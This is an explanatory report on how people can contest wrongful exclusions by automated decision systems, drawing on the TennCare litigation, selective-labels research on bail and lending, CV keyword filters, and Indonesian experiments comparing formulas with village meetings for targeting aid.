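# Contestability of automated decisions, and whether human oversight makes exclusions visible

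## What do contestability, oversight and exclusion mean?

Contestability is the degree to which people can question a decision, get someone to reconsider it and get it reversed because it is wrong. This report concerns automated decisions, which are decisions about a person that software makes or largely determines. The software may follow a fixed formula, such as an income limit, or it may be a machine-learning model, which derives its rule from records of past cases. Public agencies, banks, employers, insurers and online platforms use such systems to decide who gets a benefit, a loan, an interview, a treatment or an account. These systems turn some people away by mistake. Many laws address this through human oversight, which means any arrangement in which people check, approve, override or supervise an automated system. Oversight helps a person who was wrongly turned away only if somebody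 can see the mistake and that person can challenge it.

### What it takes to overturn a refusal

TennCare, the Medicaid programme of the US state of Tennessee, provides public health insurance to people on low incomes and uses software to work out who is eligible. According to Gizmodo's *Judge Rules $400 Million Algorithmic System Illegally Denied Thousands*, a federal judge found that the system often failed to load the right data and assigned people to the wrong households. A mother could lose her cover, for example, because the program placed her in a household with a higher income than her own.

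She needs notice, meaning a letter that reaches her and tells her that her cover has ended and that she may object. She needs reasons, because she can't answer a bare "not eligible". She needs the evidence, in this case the household record the program used, so that she can check it against the facts. Someone with the power to reverse the decision must then review it. If she wins, she needs a remedy, which means having her cover restored and the bills she ran up without it paid. Other families need the agency to correct the software, because the fault that misplaced her has probably misplaced them too.

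Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, found much the same sequence in submissions to an Australian consultation on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). A person learns about the decision and how to challenge it, receives an explanation, finds a way to have the decision reviewed, and gets a new decision, which may also be open to challenge.

TennCare fell short at several of these steps. The court's findings included incorrect notices, hidden reconsideration policies, and unwritten appeal policies that contradicted the written rules, according to Selendy Gay (2024), a law firm that represented the enrollees and so is not a neutral source. WKMS (2024) reported from the ruling that TennCare took months to fix system-wide errors that had wrongly ended disabled people's coverage. Thirty-five children and adults filed the suit in 2020, and the court ruled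 four years later. The judge wrote that it should not take "luck, perseverance, and zealous lawyering" for people to get coverage they are entitled to.

Claimants needed these things long before software made the decisions. The lecture slides *Contestability and Law* describe *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the US Supreme Court upheld John Kelly's complaint that New York City had stopped his welfare payments without a full hearing.

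Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, distinguishes five ways a challenge to an automated decision can fail. The person may get no reason, get a reason but no way to check it, have evidence but nowhere to take it, or reach a forum that has no standards for deciding whether a challenge succeeds. The person may also win and see nothing change, as when a bureau admits an error but doesn't correct the record. Duties to explain decisions address only the first failure. A loan applicant who is told she has "insufficient credit history" knows why she was refused, but she still cannot tell whether the lender read her record correctly.

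Stewart also coded 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. In the finished cases, challengers who obtained at least some evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, and those who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because one person did all the coding and only disputes that reached a formal channel could enter the sample. A case also counted as having partial access if the challengers could state a specific, testable claim about the system, which is already a good part of a winning argument. Stewart therefore makes no causal claim. Evidence is also not enough by itself. In six cases against online platforms, the challengers had full access but lost every time because US law shields platforms from liability.

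All five failures concern one person's challenge, but the last need on the list, correction for everyone else, can go unmet even when individuals win. Lyons and colleagues give the example of Australia's robodebt scheme. For four years, the government used computers to match welfare payments against tax returns and sent people debt notices that pressed them to prove they owed nothing. Many recipients never contested their notices. An appeals tribunal overturned some debts for reasons that applied to the whole scheme, but the government kept it running. The government conceded that the scheme was unlawful and agreed to refunds only after a class action.

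### Exclusions, gaps and who can see them

An exclusion is a refusal, removal or omission that denies a person something others receive. Many exclusions are correct. A refusal is wrongful if it is mistaken by the decision-maker's own criteria. For example, the mother in Tennessee qualifies under TennCare's rules, and the program misapplied them. She might also think the rules themselves are unfair, but that is a separate complaint, and proof of a data error doesn't support it.

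A system can leave out people or facts before it makes any decision, because its data or categories have no place for them. Suppose an employer's software searches a database of online profiles and invites the best matches to apply. A skilled welder who has no profile receives neither an invitation nor a rejection. She has lost a chance that others got, but she can't challenge a decision because nobody has sent her one.

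The person excluded, the organisation that decides, and outsiders such as regulators, journalists and researchers may each be able to see that something has gone wrong. Most rejected applicants know they were rejected, but far fewer can tell whether it was a mistake.

Sometimes the person affected could recognise an error that the organisation cannot. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) imagine a mortgage applicant, Aisha, whom a bank's automated system refuses because its record shows debts too high for her income. The record is out of date. Aisha would spot the error as soon as she saw the figure, but the bank has only its own record to go by and no particular reason to check it. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) argues more generally that a decision-maker who could identify in advance the people a rule misjudges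 could correct the rule for them. Organisations are therefore normally unaware of errors of this sort.

In other cases, people know about a decision but cannot get the information they need to check it. Seven teachers in Houston and their union went to court over an algorithm that scored teachers' performance and led to the termination of contracts. According to Pursuit (2021), the company behind the algorithm treated its equations, source code and assumptions as trade secrets. The teachers therefore had no way of finding out whether their scores had been calculated correctly.

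Outsiders may see patterns of exclusion that no single applicant can. Stewart cites a case against iTutorGroup, a company whose hiring software filtered out applicants over 55, which ended in a $365,000 settlement. A rejected applicant saw only their own rejection, which might have had any cause. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces the law against job discrimination, could see the pattern by examining results across many applicants.

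A decision can be visible to all three audiences and still not be contestable. In 2020 Ofqual, the UK exam regulator, used an algorithm to set students' final grades after the pandemic stopped exams. Students, officials and the press could all see the results and argue about them. But one of the main criticisms, according to Pursuit, was that students had no process for appealing their grades. Protests eventually led Ofqual to withdraw the grades.

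### Four jobs for people

Laws and guidelines often mention "a human" in the process without specifying what the human does. The human could have at least four roles, and the role determines who sees which cases.

A caseworker may read applications and choose among them without software. Software replaced this arrangement, so it is the fair comparison, although strictly it is not oversight of software. In a second arrangement, the software proposes and a person approves each output before it takes effect. That person may see every case, but only as the software presents it. In a third, a person reviews decisions after they are made, but only for decision subjects (the people whom the decisions concern) who ask. The reviewer never sees the cases of people who gave up or did not know that they could ask. In a fourth, a supervisor of the whole system monitors error rates and complaints and can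 change the rule or switch the system off, but works from totals and may never open an individual file.

Neither the approver nor the reviewer sees the welder who has no profile. A recruiter searching for candidates might find her, and a supervisor might notice that people like her are missing, but only if they look outside the database.

Having a human approve a decision can also affect a person's right to have another human review it. Marco Almada, in *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019), asks whether a legal right to human intervention should cover only decisions with no human involvement, or every decision that automation effectively shapes. If it covers only the former, an organisation that adds a human approver may no longer have to offer a reviewer. Matthew Thomas and Katie Miller, two academics who wrote to the Australian consultation, thought people should have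 a right to human review even when a human made the final decision with AI assistance. Almada also cautions that the person who intervenes may introduce new biases.

### Contestation and recourse

A refused applicant can object that the decision was wrong, or ask what to do differently next time. Researchers call the second response recourse. The applicant accepts the present decision as correct and changes their own circumstances to get a better one later. In Huang and Grote's example, a job applicant learns that one more internship would have got her an interview, so she can go and find one.

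Recourse helps a rejected applicant get a different decision in future. It assumes cooperation, in that the applicant accepts the refusal as sound and trusts the advice. Contestation challenges a decision already made, and it is adversarial. The person affected alleges an error, and the organisation may prefer that nobody find one, because it could lose trust or face liability. Recourse and contestation also require different information. Useful advice concerns things a person can change, such as savings or work experience, whereas a complaint of discrimination usually concerns things she cannot, such as race or age.

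Confusing the two does harm. If Aisha has already paid off her debts and the bank has failed to record it, advice to reduce them is useless to her. Worse, she may take the advice as confirmation that the refusal was right. An organisation could offer recourse freely for years without having to examine its own mistakes.

### A narrow account and a broad one

Philosophers and designers disagree about how much the word contestability should cover. Huang and Grote define it by information alone. They call a decision contestable if the person it concerns receives enough information to serve "as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked", where "revoked" also covers correction, reconsideration or a rerun. The information need not explain how the model works; a statement of how uncertain the model's output was for the applicant might be enough. It must be compelling enough to meet a triggering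 standard, which requires showing a serious enough possibility of error to start a review, but it need not meet the overturn standard of being sufficient to reverse the decision.

They contrast this with a much wider account by Kars Alfrink and colleagues (2023), who argue that contestability protects people against fallible, unaccountable, illegitimate and unjust decisions by guaranteeing that a human can intervene. That intervention is part of "a procedural relationship between decision-subjects and human controllers". On this view contestability covers a system's whole life, from design to monitoring, and Alfrink and colleagues list features and practices that support it.

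Huang and Grote object that the wide account treats two different tasks as one. Showing that a bank may reasonably use a model on its customers requires testing, statistics and expert judgement about the model's overall record, while showing that the model got Aisha wrong requires facts about Aisha. A model can be accurate on average and still be mistaken about her, so a bank could produce many audits without addressing her case. The objection seems right, and a definition has a serious weakness if it lets an organisation count those audits as an answer to her.

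The narrow account is precise, but it has three limits. It covers only people who have received an unfavourable decision, so it leaves out the welder in the gap. It also assumes full automation, which Huang and Grote concede is unrealistic in some settings. Where a person has the final say, that person may misuse a good recommendation or correct a bad one, so the decision subject has to question both the system's recommendation and the person's reasoning. Finally, information alone cannot reverse a decision. Huang and Grote write "as a basis" because a challenge also depends on background conditions such as suitable laws. Under their definition, someone with excellent evidence but no forum to present it in would have contestability and still be unable to get the decision reversed.

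*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) identifies a different omission. It argues that accounts focused on the system and its features pay too little attention to why people contest, whether an organisation's culture tolerates criticism, and outside monitoring. For example, an appeal button is of little use if the staff who handle appeals treat every one as a nuisance.

### The case for a right to contest

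Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that the United States should give individuals a right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. They want this right to supplement the regulation of whole systems in advance, which American proposals had concentrated on. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* argues that the Constitution already requires contestability across a wide range of government decisions. Private lenders and platforms have no such constitutional duty, so a new right would change most there. The European Union already gives individuals a right to contest certain fully automated decisions, under Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation.

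Kaminski and Urban sort the possible designs along two axes. The first runs from contestation rules to contestation standards. A rule fixes in advance what notice people get, how long they have to complain and how soon an answer is due. A standard gives people only a right to contest and leaves the procedure to later decision-makers, public or private. The second axis runs from designs that set only the procedure to designs that also set the grounds on which a challenge can succeed. Under a standard, a company that wrongly refuses an applicant may get to design the process for correcting its own mistake.

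An individual right to contest decisions can favour people who are better able to use it. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* discusses appeals against algorithmic grades and expects wealthier students to bring more of them, which could leave the results more unequal than the machine made them. It favours treating an appeal as a complaint that the instrument is badly calibrated, so that one student's challenge calls the whole system into question. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for variations on a group right to contest, which would spread the burden. Unequal use is a strong objection to relying on appeals alone, but a weaker one to Kaminski and Urban's proposal, which also includes systemic regulation.

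A 2019 Australian consultation offers evidence of what people expect from such a process. The government had proposed contestability as an ethical principle in its own right, and Lyons and colleagues analysed the 65 published submissions that touched on contesting, appeals or remedies. Contributors disagreed on whether contestability was an end in itself or a means to fairness and accountability, but they saw it as protection for individuals against a more powerful party. Many wanted the right to be enforceable, and many wanted redress after a successful challenge. Some asked for class actions, or for representatives who could contest decisions on behalf of people who could not do so themselves.

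Most of the contributors were academics or businesses, and Lyons and colleagues acknowledge that the submissions included little from the vulnerable groups such systems affect most severely. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) have since studied the needs of decision subjects themselves in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*. The Australian submissions mostly proposed the processes already used for human decisions, namely internal complaints, ombudsmen, tribunals and courts, and a number insisted on a human reviewer. A few raised concerns about fatigue, bias and the volume of cases. Hardly any addressed whether procedures designed to catch human errors would also catch software errors.

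## Why are wrongful refusals hard to see?

Nobody can correct a mistaken refusal until someone suspects a mistake, and organisations get less evidence of their mistaken refusals than of their mistaken approvals. When a bank lends to someone who then defaults, the loss appears in its accounts. If it refuses someone who would have repaid, she borrows elsewhere or goes without, and the bank never learns that she would have repaid.

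Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is the true outcome that a model is supposed to predict, in this case whether the borrower repaid, and the labels are selective because only accepted applicants have one. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) illustrates this with bail, where a judge can find out whether a defendant would come back to court only if she releases him before trial.

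*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) expresses the problem as an equation, Y = Z × Y*. Y* is the true outcome, Z is 1 for a person who was selected and 0 for a person who wasn't, and Y is the recorded outcome. In a lending example, Y* is 1 for someone who would default and 0 for someone who would repay. A refused applicant has a Y of 0 whether or not she would have defaulted, and so does a borrower who repaid in full. An analyst who ignores Z will therefore confuse refused applicants with borrowers who repaid. Dropping the refused applicants avoids that confusion, but the analyst can then measure the model's accuracy only on people the bank approved.

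The imbalance also affects how the bank changes its rules over time. Each default gives the bank a reason to be stricter, but it never finds out when it has turned away a good customer, which would be a reason to be more generous.

### A strict loan officer and a lenient one

The bank can still learn something about the people it refuses if its staff disagree with each other. Suppose it assigns 2,000 applicants at random to two loan officers, who reach these results:

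| | Applicants | Accepted | Defaulted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict officer | 1,000 | 600 | 20 | 580 |
| Lenient officer | 1,000 | 700 | 35 | 665 |
| Difference | 0 | 100 | 15 | 85 |

The lenient officer approved 700 applicants, of whom 35 defaulted, and the strict officer approved 600, of whom 20 defaulted. The lenient officer's extra 100 borrowers therefore produced 15 extra defaults, and the other 85 repaid. Because the bank assigned applicants to the officers at random, the strict officer must have refused about 100 similar people. The extra borrowers' default rate was 15%, which can't be worked out from the officers' overall default rates of 3.3% and 5% alone.

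The calculation assumes that the caseloads are comparable, which random assignment ensures on average, and that the lenient officer accepts everyone the strict one would have accepted, which is seldom true of real people. Suppose the lenient officer refuses 50 applicants whom the strict one would have accepted, 5 of whom would have defaulted, and accepts 150 whom he would have refused, 20 of whom default. The table would look the same, but the strict officer would be refusing 130 people who would have repaid, and the bank would count only 85.

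The caseloads are also so small that chance alone could have put the difference in defaults anywhere from about 1 to 29, so a bank would want many more cases before it trusted the figure. It would also have to check that the officers offered the same loan terms and chased late payments equally hard.

Even if the figure is reliable, the strict officer's refusals may not have been wrong by the bank's own criteria. He made about 85 mistakes if the bank wants to lend to anyone who will repay, but he applied its policy correctly if that policy is to refuse any group in which more than one borrower in ten defaults. Either way, nobody can identify those 85 applicants. An applicant he refused could complain that another officer might have accepted her, but she couldn't use the table to prove that she would have repaid. The comparison also provides no information about the roughly 300 people in each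 pile whom both officers would refuse.

### The same comparison in bail courts

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used differences between judges in this way. Courts had assigned defendants to judges more or less at random, and some judges released many more people than others. The researchers built a model that predicted what a defendant would do if released, to find out whether its predictions would lead to better release decisions than the judges made.

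Court records can be used to check a model's decision to jail someone whom a judge released, but not its decision to release someone whom a judge jailed, because they contain only what released defendants went on to do. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, had the model pick the riskiest of them to jail, and compared the result with the record of stricter judges. Since the model only removes people from the released group, the outcomes of those who remain are known. Lakkaraju and colleagues call a method of this kind contraction. In the bank example, it would mean taking the lenient officer's 700 borrowers, letting a model remove 100, and counting the defaults among the remaining 600. Fewer than 20 defaults would suggest that the model chose better than the strict officer.

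In one of the bail study's policy simulations, the model could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The simulated policy also jails some people whom the judges released, and the crimes this prevents offset those committed by the extra defendants it releases, so the second figure doesn't mean that 41.9% of the jailed defendants were harmless. Still, a reduction that large is hard to explain unless judges were jailing many people who posed less risk than others they released.

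Judges also know things that the data don't contain, such as how a defendant behaves in court. If they release only teenagers who aren't in gangs, and the data don't record gang membership, the released teenagers will be safer than jailed ones with identical files. A model tested only on the released group will look better than it is. Randomly assigning cases to judges reduces this problem by letting researchers compare judges who faced similar defendants, but it can't show what the jailed defendants would have done if released. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* offers only a range of possible results when decision-makers had information that the data lack. To get a single figure, it has to assume that the recorded facts account for who was selected and that every kind of person had some chance of selection.

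Other researchers have tried to do without the orderly-officer assumption. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* describes a hypothetical judge who releases nearly everyone. If courts assigned her cases at random, the misconduct rate among the people she released would be close to the true rate for all defendants, including those whom other judges jailed. This would hold even if the other judges ranked defendants differently. No such judge exists, so the method uses the variation in real judges' release rates to estimate what her results would have been.

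Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* describes a later study by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, who analysed 758,027 pretrial decisions in New York City. He estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This figure is a share of judges, not decisions, and it doesn't identify any defendant whom a judge wrongly jailed. All of these methods detect wrongful refusals only in aggregate. They might persuade a court system to change its practice, but a jailed defendant can't cite them as evidence about his own case.

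### What a fixed cut-off takes away

Suppose the bank now replaces both officers with a model that scores each applicant from 0 to 1,000 and refuses everyone below 600. This is fairer in one respect, since the decision no longer depends on which officer opens the file. But the disagreement between officers was the bank's only source of information about the people it refused. Now nobody who scores 580 gets a loan, so the bank can't observe whether people with that score would repay. It can guess that people who scored 595 would behave much like borrowers who scored 605, but it has almost no basis for a guess about people who scored 400.

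Many statistical corrections for selective data assume that every kind of applicant, as defined by the recorded facts, had some chance of acceptance. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is rarely reasonable even when humans decide, because they refuse some kinds of people so consistently that none enters the labelled data, where outcomes are known. A fixed cut-off also keeps out everyone below it, including people on whom two officers would have disagreed. The bank cannot rely on the model's confidence estimates for these people either, because there are no outcomes to check them against.

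Retraining the model on newer data won't fix this, because the newer data come from people the old model accepted. Other banks may accept some of the people this bank refuses, and so learn about them, unless many of those banks buy the same model.

A bank can estimate how many applicants it wrongly refuses by lending to a random sample of those below its cutoff. Say it would normally refuse the 2,000 applicants a year who score between 550 and 599, but it lends to 100 of them chosen at random. If 12 default, it can estimate that about 88% of the other 1,900, or roughly 1,670 people, would have repaid. The bank bears the cost of the 12 bad loans. Releasing a random sample of defendants who would otherwise be refused bail is harder to justify, because a mistaken release may harm someone who never agreed to the experiment.

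### Hiring people in order to learn about them

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) applies the idea to recruitment, using a more calculated choice than a lottery. It treats hiring as a contextual bandit problem. In a bandit problem, a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") must decide whether to keep playing the machine that has paid best so far or try others that might pay better. "Contextual" means the gambler has some information about each machine, just as a recruiter has a CV for each candidate.

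A standard hiring model ranks candidates by their estimated chance of success, based on people the firm has interviewed before. An exploring model adds a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose the firm has interviewed many people like one candidate, so the model puts her chance of success at 12%, give or take 2 points. It has interviewed hardly anyone like a second candidate, whose estimate is 10%, give or take 8. The standard model picks the first. The exploring model compares the top of each range, 14% against 18%, and picks the second. After the firm interviews him, the result goes into the data and makes the estimate for people like him more certain. The method therefore favours the candidates the firm knows least about, who aren't necessarily the ones just below the cutoff.

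According to MIT Sloan, the researchers ran their models on nearly 90,000 applications that a Fortune 500 company received over 40 months. The company rejected about 95% of applicants based on their CVs alone, and only 10% of those who passed this stage accepted a job offer. The researchers compared the exploring model with one that never changed, one that updated after a round of 100 applicants, and the company's own decisions.

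Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4% of the people the company interviewed. A standard model would have reduced their share to 4.2%, and the exploring model would have raised it to 24.3%. Li and colleagues also found that the candidates the exploring model chose were more likely to be hired than those the recruiters chose. If that is right, the company had been passing over good candidates, and a standard model would have passed over even more of them.

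The study is a simulation on past records, and the company never used the exploring model to choose whom to interview. The researchers therefore had to estimate whether an interview would have led to a job for candidates the company had turned away, which is the selective labels problem again. The study also defined success as receiving and accepting an offer, so a candidate who would have done the job well but whom the company's interviewers would have disliked counts as a failure.

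### Rejections that nobody explains

A refused borrower at least knows that a bank turned her down, but job applicants often know less. Many large employers use software to filter CVs before a recruiter reads any, and some of these filters look for exact words. A candidate who writes "machine learning using scikit-learn" may fail a search for "statistical modeling with Python", although the skills overlap heavily.

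Fofanah (2026) simulated this in *The Algorithmic Barrier*. He generated 1,000 CV-job pairs and counted candidates with at least 80% of the required skills as qualified. He worded each skill at random, using synonyms, acronyms and alternative titles. A keyword filter rejected 239 of the 500 qualified candidates, while a filter that compared meanings instead of words rejected only 51.

Fofanah built the variation in wording into the simulation himself, so these numbers don't show how often real filters go wrong. He also acknowledges that the direction of the result was to be expected. The simulation is more useful for showing why an employer might never notice wrongful refusals. Fofanah could count the 239 because he had decided in advance who was qualified, and an employer has no such list. The employer does notice unqualified people who get through, because somebody has to interview them.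 By the simulation's rates, the keyword filter let through about 30 unqualified candidates and the filter based on meaning let through nearly 290. A hiring manager would probably complain about the filter based on meaning and be content with the keyword filter.

Fofanah also cites a Harvard Business School study by Fuller and colleagues that counted more than 27 million "hidden workers" in the United States, people who are able and willing to work but remain locked out of jobs. He first describes all 27 million as screened out by automated processes, then attributes "much of this" to rigid filters. The weaker claim is more believable. By Fofanah's own account, the filters' errors go unrecorded and rejected candidates rarely learn the reason, so nobody could have reached 27 million by counting filter rejections. The total almost certainly comes from counting people who lack work, or enough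 work, and then asking why. It is safer to treat it as an estimate of how many people employers overlook for various reasons, with filters as one suspected cause.

Some of those people may not have been wrongly refused. If an employer requires continuous employment, software that rejects a woman who left work for three years to care for her father has applied the rule correctly.

### How it looks to the applicant

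For *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals*, Imteyaz, Liang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 blind and low-vision people, ten of them unemployed, in the summer of 2024 about looking for work. Several were convinced that software was rejecting them before anyone had read their applications. One said that employers can now push a button and "you're gone in a second", perhaps for not using a certain word often enough. Another feared that software would reject everyone who says they don't drive, whereas a person might have offered them an interview anyway.

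Participants guessed what the filters looked for because no employer had told them. One pasted job adverts into a word-cloud generator and used the most frequent words in her cover letters. Another asked ChatGPT which keywords it would look for in a given job. Some believed that filters also judged the layout of a CV, which they could not see and so could not check. One participant said she could not reach the point where she could explain how she does things differently.

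All of this effort goes into the next application, so it is recourse in the sense used earlier, and it leaves the last rejection unexamined. To contest that rejection, the participants would have needed to know that a filter had made it, and they had no way to find out. Silence from an employer looks the same whether a filter discarded the CV, a recruiter read it and preferred someone else, or the job was no longer available.

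The interviews can't establish how often filters wrongly reject blind applicants, because they record what participants believed and the researchers did not question employers. Four of the 17 participants had not applied for any job in the previous year. Most participants were fairly comfortable with digital technology, so people who struggle with it may fare worse than the study suggests.

### People with no refusal to point to

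Some people drop out before they can be rejected. Imteyaz and colleagues cite earlier research in which only 28% of blind and low-vision job seekers could complete applications on their own. A form may lack the labels that a screen reader needs, or time out before the applicant has finished. If she gives up halfway, the employer may have no record of an application or a refusal, and an audit comparing accepted with rejected applicants would miss her.

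Others never learn that there was anything to apply for. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2014), in *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, explains how advertising companies track what people read, watch and search for online, build profiles from it, and use these to decide who sees which advert. Firms can also use the profiles to exclude people from a campaign. This hardly matters if the advert is for football tickets, but people who aren't shown an advert for a job or a cheap loan lose a real chance without knowing it. The thesis, a legal study now more than a decade old, establishes that firms could do this but does not measure how often anyone lost a job or a loan that way.

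The advertiser may not notice the exclusion either. It can only count clicks from people who saw the advert. If it uses those clicks to decide whom to target next, the group it left out will continue to look uninterested.

Medical records can produce a similar error, because a diagnosis is recorded only if a doctor orders the test for it. Suppose doctors seldom test patients from one group, and the builders of a model treat every untested patient as healthy. The model will then rate that group as low risk, and a hospital that uses the model to decide whom to test will test them even less. The untested patients receive no refusal because they are never offered a test, and the data appear to confirm that they didn't need one.

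Comparing decision-makers doesn't help with any of these people. The lenient loan officer's results help us assess the strict officer's refusals because both officers received similar applications, but the skilled welder with no online profile isn't in any employer's pool of applicants. Finding her requires evidence other than the record of decisions. Imteyaz and colleagues suggest looking at the step where people abandon an online form, which employers may already have on record. If many applicants who use screen readers stop at the same page, the employer has reason to suspect a problem with that page.

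## Are exclusions easier to see when people do the selecting?

The welder with no online profile is missing from employers' databases, but people who have worked with her know how good she is. A selector with similar knowledge might include people whom software would miss. But human selectors also have friends, grudges and limited patience, and they may keep no record of whom they passed over. Researchers in Indonesia compared selection by a statistical formula with selection by village meetings, checking both against a separate survey.

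### Choosing the poorest households in 640 villages

Indonesia's government had a practical reason to run the experiment. *Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) cites a World Bank estimate that an earlier cash programme missed 47% of the poor in 2005–06. Villagers protested about the lists of recipients, and more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part in the programme.

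The experiment covered one neighbourhood, of 54 households on average, in each of 640 villages. Selected households would get a single payment of about $3, slightly more than a labourer's daily wage. The government fixed the number of payments for each neighbourhood in advance, and a random draw determined how the neighbourhood would choose the recipients.

About a third of the villages used a formula called a proxy means test. Governments use such tests where most poor people have no payslips or tax records to prove their income. Surveyors visited every household and recorded 49 facts, such as what the walls were made of, whether the family had a motorbike and how much schooling the head of the household had. The government had already used older surveys to estimate how each fact related to a household's consumption per person. A computer used those estimates to pick the households with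 the lowest predicted consumption. On average, the formulas accounted for just under half of the variation in consumption between households.

Another third held a meeting. A facilitator wrote each household's name on a card, shuffled the cards and hung up a string, with one end for the best-off and the other for the poorest. He held up two cards, asked which household was better off, and attached them to the string. He then placed the remaining cards one at a time in relation to those already there. The ranking took about an hour and forty minutes on average. The poorest households received the payments, but nobody at the meeting knew how many there would be.

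The remaining villages used both methods. The meeting ranked households first. Surveyors then visited the ones ranked poorest, one and a half times as many as there were payments, and used the formula to choose the recipients from this group. A poor household that the meeting had ranked as too well off to be visited could not receive a payment.

Before anyone in the villages had heard of the programme, an independent survey company asked a random sample of households how much they consumed. To count each method's errors, Alatas and colleagues classed a household as poor if it consumed less than about $2 per person per day, adjusted for local prices. The table's figure for each kind of meeting is the average for the formula villages plus the estimated difference for that kind of meeting.

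| | Formula | Meeting | Meeting, then formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households wrongly included or left out | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Poor households left out | 52% | 54% | 53% |
| Poorest half of the poor left out | 48% | 47% | 47% |
| Non-poor households paid | 18% | 23% | 22% |
| Complaint cards per neighbourhood | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Complaints to the neighbourhood head | 4.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 |

The formula made slightly fewer errors overall, and the clearest difference was in payments to people who weren't poor. The differences in how many poor households were left out are small enough to be chance. Every method missed more than half of the poor, but the survey sample contained 2,028 poor households and only about 1,720 recipients, so even perfect selection would have missed 15%. People also report their consumption inexactly, which probably makes all three methods look worse than they were.

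The order in which the meetings considered households affected who got a payment. The facilitator took the cards in random order, so the researchers could compare households that came up early with those that came up late. Those at the end were about 5 percentage points more likely to get a payment, and most of the additional mistakes were payments to better-off households, perhaps because people had grown tired of comparing. Because the number of payments was fixed, a poor family could lose its place this way, and no villager could have noticed. The researchers also looked for favouritism, but local leaders and their relatives were about 7 percentage points less likely to be on the list when a meeting chose than when the formula did.

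### What fewer complaints mean

In every village, whatever the selection method, programme staff posted the list of recipients in public places such as food stalls and mosques. They left a box and a stack of complaint cards beside it, and one question on the card was whether any poor household was missing. Publishing the list made exclusions unusually easy to see. Even in the formula villages, where people had played no part in the selection, they could notice that a poor neighbour wasn't on it. A bank could hardly publish the names of the people it had refused.

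Meetings drew about 60% fewer complaint cards than the formula, although they left out about the same share of the poor. So fewer wrongful refusals, as the government would define them, can't explain the drop in complaints. Villagers may have defined "poor" differently, or they may have been more willing to accept a list that their neighbours had drawn up.

There is good evidence that the villagers meant something different by "poor". The survey had asked households to rank one another privately from poorest to richest. The researchers compared those rankings with each method's, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The formula scored 0.51 and the meetings 0.75. Measured against consumption, the formula did better, at 0.45 to 0.39. Villagers also considered a family's ability to earn, for example by treating widows as poorer than their consumption suggested. Where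 a meeting chose, the village made the decision, and by its criteria the meetings probably made fewer mistakes than the formula. But a family gets nothing if the government counts it as poor and its neighbours don't, and those neighbours have no reason to fill in a card for it.

Acceptance also played a part. In half of the meeting villages, only a few local leaders could attend, yet people there were just as satisfied as in villages that had invited everybody, so taking part does not explain their satisfaction. Alatas and colleagues suspect that knowing a local process had taken place was enough. But villagers also wanted fewer changes to the meetings' lists, so the choice of names may have mattered too.

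*Community Targeting at Scale* (Sumarto, Satriawan and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment in Indonesian villages, where either a meeting or a formula chose the recipients of a programme worth almost $1,000 per family over six years. People were again more satisfied where a meeting had made the choice, but this time they did not ask for significantly fewer changes to the list. In the formula villages, 55% said the list had missed a poor household. The figure for the meeting villages was only 2.5 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison is less clean than in the first experiment because these meetings started with the formula's picks for about three-quarters of the places and then added and removed names, so the two kinds of list may have been much alike.

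In Niger, by contrast, villagers slightly preferred formulas to selection by local committees, and people who had received nothing tended to prefer formulas too. Premand and Schnitzer (2018), in *Efficiency, Legitimacy and Impacts of Targeting Methods*, randomly assigned 318 villages to selection by committees, by a proxy means test or by a formula meant to find families short of food. Households selected by the proxy means test consumed 15% less than those selected by committees. Some committee members tried to manipulate the selection, and almost half of the people surveyed thought members might try to benefit themselves. The committees also missed people because they knew too little about them, though comparing the rankings of several committees reduced both problems.

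Premand and Schnitzer also found that recipients considered the selection much more legitimate than non-recipients did, though the two groups differed only slightly in how accurate they thought it was. An overall satisfaction score can therefore hide the opinion of the people left out. An agency that chose its method by villagers' opinions would have picked meetings in Indonesia and perhaps a formula in Niger, without learning how many poor families it had missed in either country.

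Local selection is better at finding people whom the records miss. When the pandemic struck in 2020, Indonesia's last systematic survey of household assets was five years old and couldn't identify families who had just lost their income. According to Sumarto and colleagues, the government let village committees go from neighbourhood to neighbourhood looking for poor households that received no aid. One of the four official categories was for poor households that earlier lists had left out. By November, more than 8 million households had received payments. In a simulation, a formula with fresh data, which the government didn't have, would have picked households that consumed somewhat less than the ones the committees chose.

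Neighbours have gaps in their knowledge too. At one meeting in the original experiment, the people present couldn't place 19 of the 67 households on the list. Those 19 were all boarders in a boarding house, and the facilitator and some villagers had to visit them. They knew to do this because the facilitator had started with a list of every household in the neighbourhood. If people had ranked only the families they could think of, they might have left the boarders out without noticing.

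### Stories, pictures and web pages that nobody sees

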